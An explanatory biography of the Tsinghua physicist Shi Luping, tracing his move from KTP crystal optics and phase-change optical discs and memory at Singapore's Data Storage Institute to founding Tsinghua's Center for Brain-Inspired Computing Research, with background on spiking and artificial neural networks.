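# Shi Luping's career: from optical data storage to brain-inspired computing at Tsinghua University

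## Who Shi Luping is and how he was trained

Shi Luping (施路平) is a Chinese physicist and engineer who directs the Center for Brain-Inspired Computing Research at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brain-inspired computing, or neuromorphic computing, is the design of chips, software and algorithms based on principles taken from the brain. Shi studied crystals for laser optics during his training, then spent more than sixteen years working on optical discs and memory chips at a government institute in Singapore. He moved to Tsinghua in March 2013.

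He has since become a leading figure in Chinese brain-inspired computing. A University of Shanghai for Science and Technology speaker profile, *Luping Shi*, credits him with leading the development of Tianjic, a chip that runs two kinds of neural network, and Tianmouc, a vision sensor. Tianjic appeared on the cover of *Nature* in 2019 and Tianmouc in 2024. According to *Lei Deng*, an Innovators Under 35 award profile of Tianjic's main designer, no team from China working on AI and chips had appeared there before 2019.

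### The career in outline

The dates below come from the month-by-month CV in Tsinghua University's *Shi Luping*. The visiting professorship in Wuhan appears only in a shorter CV, *Shi, Luping* (2019), from the IDG/McGovern Institute for Brain Research at Tsinghua University.

| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 1978 – Dec 1981 | Shandong University, Department of Physics | Diploma in experimental physics |
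| Feb 1981 – Jul 1985 | Shandong University | Research assistant |
| Sept 1985 – Jul 1988 | Shandong University, Institute of Crystal Materials | Master's degree |
| Aug 1988 – Aug 1989 | Shandong University, national key laboratory of crystal materials | Lecturer |
| Sept 1989 – Dec 1992 | University of Cologne | Doctor of Science |
| Jan – Dec 1993 | Fraunhofer Institute for Applied Optics and Precision Engineering, Germany | Postdoctoral researcher |
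| Feb 1994 – Jul 1996 | City University of Hong Kong, Photonics Center | Postdoctoral researcher |
| Aug 1996 – Mar 2013 | Data Storage Institute, Singapore | Scientist, later director of several laboratories |
| 2009 – 2011 | Huazhong University of Science and Technology | Visiting professor |
| From Mar 2013 | Tsinghua University, Department of Precision Instrument | Professor; director of the national engineering research centre for optical memory |
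| From Sept 2014 | Tsinghua University | Director of the Center for Brain-Inspired Computing Research |

Most public information about Shi's life comes from pages like these, written by his employers or by conferences that invited him, probably using material he supplied. They agree on the main points: he earned a doctorate in Cologne in 1992, worked in Singapore from 1996 to 2013, and then moved to Tsinghua. If the pages share one source, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. His papers are a better check because journals and conferences recorded his address and the date when they published them. Those records place him at the City University of Hong Kong in 1995 and 1996.

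Some of the dates conflict. Tsinghua University says Shi started work as a research assistant in February 1981, ten months before he finished his diploma at the same university. The year may be a typo for 1982, which would remove the overlap, but the IDG/McGovern Institute also gives 1981. The institute lists him as an assistant engineer in the university's experimental centre, not a research assistant.

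The founding date of the Tsinghua centre is also uncertain. One line of Shi's longer CV has him directing it from March 2013, and another from September 2014. Falling Walls, a science conference, writes in its profile *Luping Shi* that he founded it in 2013. The Center for Brain-Inspired Computing Research itself gives September 2014, and Tsinghua University's *Research survey* has Shi arriving in 2013 and founding the centre the next year. September 2014 is the better date for the centre, and the earlier one probably marks his arrival.

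Smaller errors suggest that nobody edited the pages closely. The shorter CV has "New research data storage Institute" for the Data Storage Institute and misspells Fraunhofer. Tsinghua University's notice of a 2022 paper in *Nature Communications* is marked as posted in January 2020. These errors don't cast doubt on the outline of Shi's career, but they are a reason not to rely on any single month the pages give.

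### Crystals and waveguides

Shi's early research centred on potassium titanyl phosphate (KTiOPO4, or KTP), a nonlinear optical crystal. Strong light passing through such a crystal can come out at a different frequency. KTP is best known for doubling the frequency of the Nd:YAG laser, a common infrared laser, to produce green light. In *Ion-exchanged optical waveguides and devices in KTiOPO4*, Shi, Pun and Chung (1995) also noted that its refractive index responds strongly to an electric field and that it withstands intense light without damage. Both properties suit it to modulators and switches, which turn a beam of light on and off or redirect it.

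The Shandong institute where Shi took his master's degree grew such crystals, which were hard to grow well. KTP tends to form twins, in which two crystals of different orientation grow together as one piece. Its basic unit is an octahedron, a titanium atom with six oxygen atoms around it. In *Formation of the Bicrystal Structure of KTiOPO4 Crystals*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (1994) compared the three ways these units can combine and derived a simple model of how the twins form. The paper appeared in July 1994, when Shi was already in Hong Kong, but it carries a Shandong address, so the work may date from his years in Shandong.

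He divided his doctorate in Cologne between the Institute of Crystallography and a laboratory for integrated optics, the technology of steering light through channels on a small chip. The public profiles give neither his dissertation title nor his supervisor's name. The closest trace is a 1994 paper by Haussühl, Shi and colleagues, *Physical properties of single crystals of KTiPO4*. One co-author, J. Liebertz, belonged to the Cologne institute, which is the address listed in an abstract by Becker, Bohatý and Liebertz on another optical crystal. Another co-author, Wang Jiyang, also worked with Shi on the Shandong paper.

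The group grew KTP and several related compounds by the flux method, in which the ingredients dissolve in a molten salt and crystallise as it cools. Their crystals measured up to 30 by 25 by 25 millimetres. Twins formed even when growth started from a perfect single-crystal seed, and the researchers located the twin boundaries by etching the surface with hot potassium hydroxide. They also measured how each crystal bent light, expanded with heat and responded to pressure and electric fields. Replacing the phosphorus with arsenic changed the electrical and electro-optic behaviour only slightly, but replacing the titanium with germanium sharply weakened it, which suggests that titanium matters most to KTP's usefulness.

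Shi spent 1993 at the Fraunhofer institute, but his profiles don't mention a project for that year. In Hong Kong, he worked with Edwin Pun and Po Chung to make waveguides in KTP crystals. Waveguides are thin layers or channels that trap light because their refractive index is higher than that of the material around them. The team made them by ion exchange, in which rubidium ions replace potassium ions near the crystal's surface and raise the refractive index there. The exchange can also be reversed. Paderborn University's *Waveguide fabrication in KTP* describes dipping a finished waveguide into molten potassium nitrate at about 350°C, which returns potassium to the top layer and leaves the light-guiding region buried below the surface.

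Shi, Pun and Chung (1996), in *Wavelength dispersion of effective refractive indices of Rb*, found a simple relation for how the refractive index of such a waveguide changes with the colour of the light, and their calculated values fitted the measurements closely. Pun, Shi and Chung (1996), in *Ion-exchanged Fe doped KTiOPO4 optical waveguides*, added iron to the crystal and found that the rubidium went deeper but raised the index less. They also looked for the photorefractive effect, a change in refractive index caused by light, because iron is a major contributor to it in lithium niobate, another crystal common in optics. They did not see the effect at any of three wavelengths from green to near infrared.

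Shi continued to work on KTP after he moved to Singapore in August 1996. *Properties of ion exchanged planar and channel optical waveguides* (Shi, Chong and colleagues, 1997) repeated the rubidium exchange in copper-doped KTP, and *Growth and characteristics of Fe-doped KTiOPO4 crystals* (Shi, Chong and Xu, 1999) still reported twins. His change to data storage was therefore gradual, and he already knew how to alter a solid's optical properties in a controlled way and measure the result.

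### How a phase-change material stores a bit

The phase-change materials he took up in Singapore work on a different principle. At room temperature they can be crystalline, with the atoms in a regular order over long distances, or amorphous, with the order extending only to near neighbours. The two forms differ in how they reflect light and how well they conduct electricity, so one can stand for a 0 and the other for a 1, and both persist without power.

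Wang, Tu and Wen explain in *Application of phase-change materials in memory taxonomy* (2017) that heat switches the material between its amorphous and crystalline states. A region becomes amorphous when it is heated above its melting point and cooled so fast that the atoms freeze in disorder. It becomes crystalline again when it is heated to between its crystallisation and melting points and cooled slowly. Crystallisation limits the switching speed because the atoms need time to arrange themselves. Only materials that crystallise within nanoseconds are useful for memory, and most of these are compounds of tellurium, selenium or sulphur. The standard one is an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium, Ge2Sb2Te5.

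On a rewritable optical disc, the heat comes from a laser. A short, strong pulse melts a tiny spot, which cools into an amorphous mark. A weaker beam erases the mark by warming it until it crystallises. To read the data, the drive shines a beam too weak to change the marks and measures how much light returns. Diffraction limits how small the focused spot can be, and therefore how much data fits on a disc.

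Phase-change random-access memory (PCRAM) does the same with electric current. Each cell holds a small volume of the material between two electrodes, and the current heats it. A strong pulse that ends abruptly leaves the material amorphous, with high resistance. A weaker, longer pulse crystallises it, which lowers the resistance. To read a cell, the chip applies a small voltage and measures how much current flows.

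An amorphous cell conducts so poorly that an ordinary voltage would barely warm it. The device is practical because the resistivity of the amorphous material drops suddenly above a certain electric field, which lets through enough current to heat it. This effect is called threshold switching. The drop happens faster than the material can warm up, so heating alone, which was physicists' first explanation, cannot account for it. Wang and colleagues describe three later models, two based on the behaviour of electrons in a strong field and one on tiny crystals that the field causes to form. They judged in 2017 that experiments had not yet shown which was right.

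A second quirk matters for anyone who wants to store more than one bit per cell. The resistance of the amorphous state creeps upward with time according to a power law,

R = R₀ × (t/t₀)^ν,

where R₀ is the resistance at an initial time t₀ and the exponent ν sets the rate. With ν at 0.1, for example, the resistance grows by about 26 per cent each time the elapsed time increases tenfold. For a cell with two states this does no harm, as it only widens the gap between them. In a cell with several intermediate levels, the levels drift at different rates and can run into one another.

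### Memory, processor and two kinds of neural network

A conventional computer stores data in one place and processes it in another, an arrangement called the von Neumann architecture after the mathematician John von Neumann. Wang and colleagues describe the storage in such a machine as a pyramid, with small, fast memory next to the processor at the top, then main memory, then hard discs and flash, and optical discs for archives at the bottom. Each level down holds more and responds more slowly. The processor therefore often waits for data, and conventional main memory uses power just to retain its contents. Phase-change materials are attractive partly because they can serve at several levels of this pyramid, from discs to main memory, and can even do some arithmetic themselves.

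Shang Dashan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microelectronics writes in his staff profile that the brain, by contrast, stores and processes information in the same place, by changing the strength of the connections between its nerve cells, and runs on about 20 watts. The Shanghai company Xunyi Xinghai says in its slides *Brain-inspired computing* (2026) that when a machine separates memory from processing, moving data around a chip takes over a hundred times as much time and power as the computation itself. It also estimates that the brain performs about 10,000 trillion operations per second per watt, against 1.5 trillion for Nvidia's A100 processor. The company develops chips that compute inside their memory, so it has a reason to stress the gap, and the figure for the brain depends heavily on what one counts as an operation. Researchers in the field generally agree, however,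 that moving data takes a lot of time and power.

Chips built on the brain's example can follow it closely or loosely, and the choice shows in the kind of network they run. An artificial neural network (ANN), the basis of deep learning, follows it loosely. Each unit receives numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

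The network learns the weights w and the offset b. The output y is also an ordinary number, which goes on to the next layer. This family includes the convolutional networks that recognise images and the LSTM networks once common in speech and translation.

A spiking neural network (SNN) stays nearer to biology. Its units exchange brief, identical pulses, and the information lies in which units fire and when. In a common version each unit has an internal voltage u that rises when pulses arrive and leaks away in between:

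τ du/dt = −u + I(t).

Here I(t) is the weighted input from other units and τ sets how quickly the voltage u fades. When u reaches a threshold, the unit sends out a pulse and resets. Because the voltage fades gradually, the unit has a short memory, which suits signals that change over time. A unit that receives no pulses needs little computation, so a chip designed for such networks can save energy by computing only when pulses arrive.

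The pulses make these networks harder to train. Deep learning adjusts weights by backpropagation, which measures the error at the output and uses derivatives to work out how much each weight contributed. A spiking unit either fires or stays silent, so its output jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Its derivative is undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else, so backpropagation can't use it to adjust the weights. Researchers can substitute a smooth approximation for the jump during training, or use local rules modelled on neuroscience, which change a connection according to the activity of the two units it joins. Wu, Shi and colleagues combined global, error-driven learning with local rules of this kind in the *Nature Communications* paper that Tsinghua University posted under the wrong year.

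## Optical discs and phase-change memory in Singapore, 1996 to 2013

### The Data Storage Institute

When Shi arrived in Singapore in August 1996, the country made about half of the world's hard-disk drives. As assembly work moved to cheaper countries, the government paid for research to bring drive design and materials work to Singapore. By 2009 the country made eight in ten high-end enterprise drives, according to a minister's speech, *Mr S Iswaran at DSI’s 20th Anniversary Dinner* (Iswaran, 2012). In 2011 the storage industry contributed S$1.7 billion to Singapore's GDP and employed more than 11,000 people.

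The Data Storage Institute did much of this research. According to A*STAR (2018), the state agency that ran it, the institute grew out of the Magnetics Technology Centre, which was founded in 1992, and took its new form in April 1997. If so, Shi joined the older centre a few months before it expanded. The institute's main purpose was magnetic technology for hard disks, so his work on optical discs and later memory chips was somewhat peripheral.

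Tsinghua University lists his posts in Singapore without dates. He worked at three grades of scientist and two of research engineer, and he directed laboratories for optical media, optical materials and systems, non-volatile memory (memory that keeps its contents without power) and artificial cognitive memory, the subject that led him towards brain-inspired computing. Falling Walls describes him as a division manager.

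Shi's most frequent co-author was Chong Tow Chong, who according to A*STAR was the institute's executive director from 1998 to 2010 and later became president of the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Miao Xiangshui worked with both of them on discs. According to the biography in Miao (2014), *A special issue on Optical Storage*, he was at the City University of Hong Kong in 1996, the year Shi left it, and at the institute from 1997. Desmond Loke joined the group's work later and was the first author of its best-known paper, on memory cells.

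Author order is a rough guide to each person's contribution. In experimental physics, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the head of a group. Chong's name is harder to interpret because he also directed the whole institute.

### Discs with a layered recording film

The faster a rewritable disc spins, the less time the laser has to erase each mark. At 18.9 metres per second, a point on the disc crosses a laser spot one micrometre wide in about 53 nanoseconds. Any part of a mark that has not crystallised by then stays on the disc and interferes with the new data. How quickly the recording material crystallises therefore limits how fast a drive can rewrite a disc.

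The Singapore group tried to speed up crystallisation by changing the structure of the film. The standard alloy, Ge2Sb2Te5, contains two parts germanium telluride (GeTe) to one part antimony telluride (Sb2Te3), and neither compound works well alone. GeTe can crystallise in 30 nanoseconds but slows sharply if its composition drifts, according to the review *High thermal stability chalcogenide phase-change materials for embedded memory applications* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025). Sb2Te3 crystallises at such a low temperature that it would not hold data reliably. The group laid the two compounds down in alternating thin films instead of mixing them into an alloy, and called this a superlattice-like structure.

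In *Study of the Superlattice-Like Phase Change Optical Recording Disks* (2000), Chong, Shi and colleagues reported making discs of this kind, which they could write, read and erase with 7-nanosecond pulses. On a static tester, where the disc does not spin, the signal did not change significantly within 10,000 overwrites. The group also heated samples, examined them with X-rays and found that Ge2Sb2Te5 had formed where the two materials met. The finished film therefore contained this alloy as well as the two original compounds, and some of its behaviour may come from the alloy.

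Chong, Shi and colleagues (2002) then tested the layered design on spinning discs. In *Superlattice-like structure for high recording speed phase change optical discs*, they compared it with discs made of two single alloys, GeSb2Te4 and GeSb4Te7, at 6.0 to 18.9 metres per second, or about 1.7 to 5.4 times the speed of a single-speed DVD (about 3.49 metres per second). At the high end, the layered disc had less jitter (errors in the timing of the signal), erased old marks more completely and was more durable. It still gave a clear signal after 100,000 write and erase cycles. At top speed it transferred 47 megabits per second, and the signal was more than 50 decibels above the noise, a power ratio of over 100,000 to one.

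The group gave two reasons for the improvement. The layered film conducts heat less well than a single alloy, so the laser's heat stays in it longer and the atoms have more time to arrange themselves. The arrangement of the layers also favours crystallisation, probably because Sb2Te3 crystallises so readily and lies next to every GeTe film. However, an amorphous mark forms only if the melted spot cools quickly, so a disc designer has to balance keeping heat in the film against letting it escape.

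The two reference alloys did not include Ge2Sb2Te5, the standard material, which the group had also found at the boundaries of its own layers. The test therefore shows that layering beat two related alloys, but not how much it improved on the standard one.

Such a film's ability to survive repeated melting is also surprising, because melting ought to mix the layers. In *Superlattice-like structure for phase change optical recording*, Chong, Shi and colleagues (2002) used X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, which identifies elements and their chemical bonds, and found the layers still in place after many cycles of melting and rapid cooling. They also projected a data rate of 140 megabits per second with a blue laser, based on measurements at 47 megabits per second.

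Chong was the first author of all three papers and Shi the second, which supports crediting Shi with a leading part in the work but not with all of it. The disc research also contributed to a national award in 2004. The group later used the layered idea in memory chips. Tsinghua University's list of Shi's publications includes a 2011 paper, with Loke as first author and Shi second, on fast switching in memory cells with superlattice-like films. A*STAR Research's *Keeping the heat on* describes another version, in which the layers formed the insulation around the cell and kept the heat of the electric pulse inside it.

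### Reading marks smaller than the laser spot

Diffraction limits how much data a disc can hold, whatever its speed. It keeps a DVD's red laser from focusing to a spot much smaller than half a micrometre. If several marks lie under the spot at once, the drive receives their combined reflection and cannot distinguish the marks.

Super-resolution discs get around this with an extra film, the mask layer, just above the recording layer. The laser is brightest at the centre of its spot, where it heats the mask enough to change the mask's optical properties. This opens a temporary "hole" narrower than the spot. Light passing through such a small hole spreads out within a fraction of a wavelength, so the recording layer must be close behind it. As the disc turns, the hole closes and a new one opens further along the track.

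The drive has to heat the mask every time it reads the disc, and the nearby recording layer crystallises when it gets warm, so repeated reading could erase the disc. In *A New Structure of Super-Resolution Near-Field Phase-Change Optical Disk*, Shi, Chong and colleagues (2001) describe their work as the first study of this problem. They used a mask of Sb2Te3 and proposed two designs with a thermal shield, an added layer that protects the recording layer from the mask's heat. Both designs were much more stable, and the researchers observed marks as small as 56 nanometres, about a tenth of the width of a DVD's laser spot.

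In *Super-resolution near-field phase change disk with Sb70Te30 mask layer* (2004), Shi, Chong and colleagues simulated how the hole and the beam interact. The signal was strongest when the mask covered nearly half the spot. It also depended on where the hole lay relative to the beam, so the reading power had to suit the speed of the disc. This would complicate a commercial drive, which has to read discs at several speeds. In the experiments, a disc with a shield between the mask and the recording layer withstood heat better than one without it, as the simulation had predicted. The smallest marks were 62 nanometres, slightly larger than in 2001.

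Shi was first author of both papers, so they are better evidence of his own research than the work on layered discs. The mark sizes warrant some caution, because recording a 56-nanometre mark is easier than reading a long row of them without errors. In 2014 Miao still counted the technique among several promising candidates for future discs.

In 2008 the institute also published a method in *Nature Photonics* for focusing a beam of light into a long, thin "needle" in which the electric field points along the direction of travel. Turquet, Zang and colleagues later created such a needle and measured it in three dimensions, reporting the work in *Demonstration of longitudinally polarized optical needles*. They described earlier experimental observations as scarce, indirect and incomplete.

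### A phase-change material that is also magnetic

In Singapore, Shi's group added iron to germanium-antimony-tellurium alloys, as he had already done with optical crystals in Hong Kong. Ordinary phase-change alloys are not magnetic in either state. Hard disks store data magnetically, so an institute founded to serve the hard disk industry had an obvious interest in a phase-change material that was also magnetic.

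The fullest account of the method is in Shi, Song and colleagues (2009), *Novel Phase Change Magnetic Material*, a US patent application based on an international filing of October 2005. It describes depositing the ingredients together as a film, for example by sputtering, so that iron atoms replace some of the original atoms in the crystal without destroying its structure. This replacement matters because small lumps of pure iron would also make the film magnetic, but that magnetism would have little to do with the phase of the surrounding alloy. The inventors wrote that they "presently believe" the replacement happens, and offered X-ray measurements of the crystal structure as evidence.

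One of their samples, which contained 4.4 per cent iron, had a coercivity of 38 oersteds, meaning that an opposing field of that strength would cancel its magnetisation. That is about 75 times the Earth's magnetic field but far below the thousands of oersteds typical of hard disks. Laser pulses could still switch the material between its two phases, and its electrical resistance resembled that of ordinary phase-change alloys.

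Song, Shi and colleagues published the main result in a 2008 journal paper, *Synthesis and Characteristics of a Phase-Change Magnetic Material*. They reported that the magnetic properties of the iron-doped alloy differ between its amorphous and crystalline states. A pulse that changes the alloy's phase therefore also changes its magnetism, and can do so quickly.

A*STAR (2008), in *New invention that could change design of future memory storage devices*, raised the more ambitious possibility of using a magnetic field to switch the phase, the reverse of the effect in the paper. It acknowledged that the team was still looking for materials that could do this. Shi said the next step would be "phase change spintronics", devices that use the magnetic spin of electrons as well as their charge.

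Song Wendong was the paper's first author and Shi the second, followed by Miao and Chong. The agency's announcement names Shi as the team's leader, and he is the first inventor on the patent application. These credits suggest that Song did most of the laboratory work and Shi directed the project. The application also lists artificial neural networks and "cognitive devices" among many possible uses, so Shi had at least considered brain-like hardware by 2005.

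### A memory cell that switches in 500 picoseconds

By the late 2000s the group had moved much of its effort from discs to PCRAM chips, which were also limited by slow crystallisation. According to Physics Today's *Quick-freezing alloy accelerates phase-change memory* (2018), writing to phase-change memory usually takes tens of nanoseconds, somewhat longer than writing to an ordinary computer's main memory.

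Choosing a material that crystallises more easily makes the chip faster but also shortens the time it can hold data. A simple model shows why. Suppose an amorphous region must cross an energy barrier E to crystallise. The average time this takes at absolute temperature T is

t = t₀ × exp(E / k_B T),

where t₀ is a constant of the material and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Lowering the barrier by 0.1 electronvolts makes crystallisation about 5 times faster at 427°C, a plausible temperature during writing. At 85°C, the temperature at which Ge2Sb2Te5 can hold data for ten years, it makes unwanted crystallisation about 25 times faster. Real crystallisation involves more than one barrier, but the conflict is the same: the designer gains a little speed and loses a lot of retention.

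Loke, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Breaking the Speed Limits of Phase-Change Memory*, changed how they operated the cell and kept the alloy the same. They primed the cell with a constant low voltage, too weak to crystallise the material, and then added a short main pulse. The primed cell crystallised in 500 picoseconds, and they could switch it back and forth with pulses of that length. Chemistry World's *Advances in the understanding of phase change materials opens up the way* reports that priming made crystallisation about ten times faster.

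Priming works because of how crystals start to grow. In the crystalline alloy, germanium or antimony atoms alternate with tellurium atoms on a cubic grid, whose smallest unit is a square ring of four atoms. According to Physics Today, such rings also occur in the amorphous material. Heat constantly creates and destroys them, and most clusters fall apart before they are large enough to survive. In an unprimed cell, much of the writing pulse passes before a lasting cluster forms. Applying a low voltage first creates some order while the cell as a whole is still amorphous, so the main pulse can start growing crystals almost at once.

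The team simulated this process on computers, as it is too small and fast to watch directly in a working cell. They used ab initio molecular dynamics, which calculates the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics and moves the atoms in very small time steps. The team traced how the phase change develops and linked the higher speed to structural order that had formed in advance. These calculations need so much computing power that they cover only a tiny piece of material. In a later study by some of the same researchers, the model contained 99 atoms, while the real cell was 90 nanometres wide.

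If each write takes 500 picoseconds, one cell could in theory accept

1 / (500 × 10⁻¹² s) = 2 × 10⁹ writes per second,

or one billion full cycles of writing and erasing. This is an upper limit that leaves out reading, cooling and the delays of the surrounding circuits. It also ignores wear. A cell that lasts a billion cycles, about the endurance A*STAR Research reported for the group's cell with layered insulation, would wear out in one second at that rate.

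The 500-picosecond figure also excludes the priming. The later study, Loke, Skelton and colleagues' *An ultrafast phase-change logic device driven by melting processes*, shows how much this can matter for the opposite change, from crystalline to amorphous. An unprimed cell needed a 25-nanosecond pulse. Priming cut the main pulse to 7 nanoseconds, but the total was still 22, so most of the saving came from doing part of the work before the main pulse. A chip could avoid waiting for the priming by keeping a low voltage on its cells all the time, but this would use extra power. The voltage might also make stored amorphous bits less stable, since it is meant to bring them closer to crystallising.

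David Wright of the University of Exeter told Chemistry World that the switching speed reported in 2012 would let phase-change memory compete with conventional main memory "at least on speed and scaling terms". *Breaking the speed limits of phase-change memory* has been cited 780 times, according to Scopus, a database of academic literature. A Chinese team later reached similar speeds without priming, by adding scandium to an antimony-tellurium alloy to make the four-atom rings last longer. Its cells crystallised in 700 picoseconds and held data slightly better than the standard alloy, but became unreliable after about a million cycles.

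The 2012 paper has eight authors. Loke is first, Shi fourth, Zhao Rong fifth, Chong seventh and Stephen Elliott of the University of Cambridge last. Zhao later worked with Shi at Tsinghua. Chemistry World describes the team as led by Shi and Elliott, which fits Shi's position as a laboratory director, although author order alone would suggest a smaller role for him.

### What became of the two technologies

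Phase-change memory reached the market. Intel used a memory based on these materials in its Optane drives, a line it decided to wind down in 2022. The 2025 review by Wang and colleagues describes a more lasting use in the small control chips of cars, where the memory has to keep its contents in a hot engine and survive soldering at 260°C. For cars, manufacturers therefore chose retention over the speed that the Singapore group had pursued. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, developed such memory with an alloy that contains extra germanium. The germanium atoms bond to one another and hinder crystallisation, which protects the data.

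Hard disks, flash memory and online storage replaced rewritable discs for most everyday uses. Some researchers still see a future for optical storage in long-term archives, and much of their work is now on recording data throughout the depth of a material instead of on a few flat layers.

A*STAR closed the Data Storage Institute as a separate unit in 2018, after much of Singapore's drive production had moved abroad, and transferred its staff to other parts of the agency. It expected their knowledge of non-volatile memory and optical storage to be useful in artificial intelligence, a field Shi had entered before he left Singapore in 2013.

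## The turn to brain-inspired computing and the founding of the Tsinghua centre

### The artificial cognitive memory proposal

Shi set out his new direction in February 2011, two years before he left Singapore. In *Artificial cognitive memory*, Shi, Yi and colleagues (2011) argued that engineers would soon run out of ways to make stored bits smaller and should start building memory that does more than store data. Shi was the first of the seven authors, Zhao Rong the fourth and Chong the last. All seven worked at the Data Storage Institute, and A*STAR paid for the research.

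They began with the limits of each kind of storage. A Blu-ray disc held 25 gigabytes a side using a 405-nanometre laser, and a shorter wavelength would have needed an optical system that nobody had developed. Hard disks had become about 300 million times denser since 1956, reaching 600 gigabits per square inch. At 10 terabits per square inch, each bit would cover only about 64 square nanometres, and heat alone can flip magnetic grains that small. Flash memory faced barriers at about 20 nanometres. They put the limit for phase-change memory, their own speciality, at 5 nanometres. They expected all existing technologies to approach their physical limits in around 15 to 20 years, roughly between 2026 and 2031.

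They then compared computer memory with human memory. A computer's memory only stores data, whereas people recall things from context, connect new information with old, and learn and predict from experience. Human memory is slower, with an access time they put at 10 milliseconds, against about 0.01 milliseconds for a machine. But the brain needs very little power, and a supercomputer using megawatts still could not match its intelligence. They therefore proposed giving memory new functions as well as more capacity, and called the result artificial cognitive memory.

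The density forecast supports this conclusion only weakly. Flash manufacturers began selling chips with stacked layers of cells in 2013, which added capacity without shrinking each cell. Hard disks did fall short of the 10 terabits per square inch that the authors expected within 8 to 10 years, and drives on sale in 2021 reached roughly a tenth of that. A better reason to combine memory and processing is the time and power that computers spend moving data between them, which would matter even if density could grow forever.

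The authors listed ten properties that the new memory should have. Among other things, it would store and process information at the same time, grow from a few cells to billions, tolerate errors and run on tens of watts or less. It would also link new information with old, which they expressed as

S(t) = f(S(t − 1), S(t − 2), …, S(t − k)), k → ∞.

Here S(t) is the state of the memory at time t, which depends on all the earlier states. The difficulty is that the paper does not specify the function f, and without it the formula fits almost any system whose past affects its present.

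They described the hardware in more detail. The basic part, an "element cell", emits pulses like a unit in a spiking neural network. An adjustable weight, acting as a synapse (the junction between two nerve cells), scales each pulse on its way to the next cell. The weights store information, so the same small circuit provides both memory and computation. Groups of cells would form modules, and modules would form a hierarchy like that of the visual cortex, where some nerve cells respond to lines at a particular angle and others combine those signals to detect more complex shapes.

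The authors considered several materials for these cells. Silicon transistors could work, but each artificial synapse needs at least two of them. By their count, the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, so copying them all would take at least 2 × 10¹⁵ transistors, far too many for one chip. A memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through it, can imitate a synapse by itself. Other researchers had reported a density of 10¹² memristors per square centimetre, at which 10¹⁵ would fit in the area of about one and a half sheets of A4 paper.

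Phase-change materials were the third candidate, and the one Shi's group knew best. Weak pulses can crystallise a cell a little at a time until its resistance drops, much as a neuron fires after enough input. A partly crystallised cell can also serve as a weight. The researchers hoped a single material could perform every function of the cell, which would make it simpler to manufacture.

They had not built any of this, and their list of remaining steps ran from materials and cells to circuits, a complete system and a way to test it. They also had more basic open questions, such as how neurons produce intelligence and whether an artificial memory should forget. Shi's later centre at Tsinghua faced the same difficulty. CBICR's *Research and development of the first heterogeneous fusion neuromorphic computer and software* describes the centre's first decade as an effort to develop such computers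 "without a complete understanding of the human brain".

### From Singapore to Beijing

Shi already had ties to China when he moved to Tsinghua in March 2013. He had been a visiting professor in Wuhan until 2011, and Innovators Under 35 reports that one of his lectures drew Deng Lei, who finished his first degree in 2012, into brain-inspired computing. Chinese search engines did not yet have an entry for the term.

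His reasons for leaving Singapore are less clear. He does not give them in his interviews with *Guangming Daily* in 2020 or Xinhua, China's state news agency, in 2021, although he talks in both about building the brain-inspired computing centre. One of his first posts at Tsinghua University was director of its national engineering research centre for optical memory, so the university was also hiring an expert in data storage. The post may have appealed to him because it offered a secure base in his old field while he organised a group in the new one.

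According to Innovators Under 35, Shi "started to organize" the centre in 2013. Tsinghua formally established it in September 2014, about eighteen months after he arrived. Profiles that give 2013 as the founding year, such as the IDG/McGovern Institute's, treat the two events as one.

Seven parts of the university set up the centre together: the departments of precision instruments, computer science, electronics, microelectronics, automation and materials, and the medical school, according to *Guangming Daily*. Shi told the newspaper that the real challenge was bringing the disciplines together, not the science or technology. Because of how universities divide their subjects, he said, nobody had the right training for the work, and brain scientists and computer scientists differ in language, culture and aims. He therefore had staff from all seven units meet for half a day every week. In seven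 years, he said, they had done only one thing, "integrate, integrate and integrate again". He also admitted that such cooperation is hard to keep up, because each team has its own needs.

In *China's brain-inspired computing team explores uncharted AI territory*, the Xinhua reporters Wang and Zhao (2021) write that Ma Songchen, one of the centre's doctoral students, had thought research meant doing whatever a supervisor assigned. Ma told them that a chip designer at the centre also had to consider what the software and the rest of the system needed.

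It is harder to establish who paid for the centre at the start. The Center for Brain-Inspired Computing Research (CBICR) says in its introduction that its field is part of the China Brain Project, but the government announced that national research programme after the centre had opened, so it cannot account for the first budget. The seven units probably supplied much of the early staff and space, since their teachers did the work.

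### The people who built it with him

Zhao Rong was the closest link with Singapore, having co-authored both the cognitive memory proposal and the paper on the 500-picosecond memory cell. Zhao is now a professor at the centre with a separate research team. According to CBICR (2024), that team worked with Shi's on networks that combine artificial and spiking units. In *2024 Top 10 Scientific and Technological Progresses of China Released* (2026), Tsinghua University names Zhao and Shi as joint leaders of the team that developed the vision chip.

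Li Guoqi also came from Singapore. According to his personal page, *Guoqi Li*, he earned his doctorate at Nanyang Technological University in 2011 and then worked at two A*STAR institutes, one of them the Data Storage Institute. He joined Tsinghua in 2014 and stayed for eight years. He researches spiking networks and ways to compress networks so that they need less computing.

Pei Jing was already at Tsinghua and, like Shi, had a background in optical discs. As late as 2014, Miao included a paper by Pei in a journal issue on optical storage. The paper was about a way to read discs ten times faster than usual.

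Deng Lei started his doctorate at Tsinghua in 2012, before Shi arrived, and became one of the centre's first students. He told Innovators Under 35 that he had felt "quite lonely without the seniors", the older students who usually guide newcomers. After finishing in 2017, he spent four years at the University of California, Santa Barbara, working on energy-efficient computer architecture. He is now an associate professor at the centre.

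The early publications show Shi's Singapore group developing into the Tsinghua team. Four of the seven people who wrote the cognitive memory proposal, including Shi and Zhao, also wrote a 2015 paper on networks of spiking neurons, with Li as a new colleague. Deng was first author of another 2015 paper, on learning in networks of memristors, with Li, Pei and Shi. Memristors were one of the materials Shi had considered in 2011, so the Tsinghua team began by working on his Singapore programme.

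Zhang Youhui brought a different approach, that of a computer architect. Tsinghua University says he received a doctorate in computer architecture in 2002 and lists his research on fast processors, neuromorphic chips and the system software that runs on them. In 2011 Shi had wanted hardware and software to merge, as they seem to in the brain. By 2020 he and Zhang were arguing that designers should separate them, as in ordinary computers, so that a program is not tied to one chip. Zhang told *Guangming Daily* that computer scientists take the theory behind this separation so much for granted that many had not noticed brain-inspired computing lacked it.

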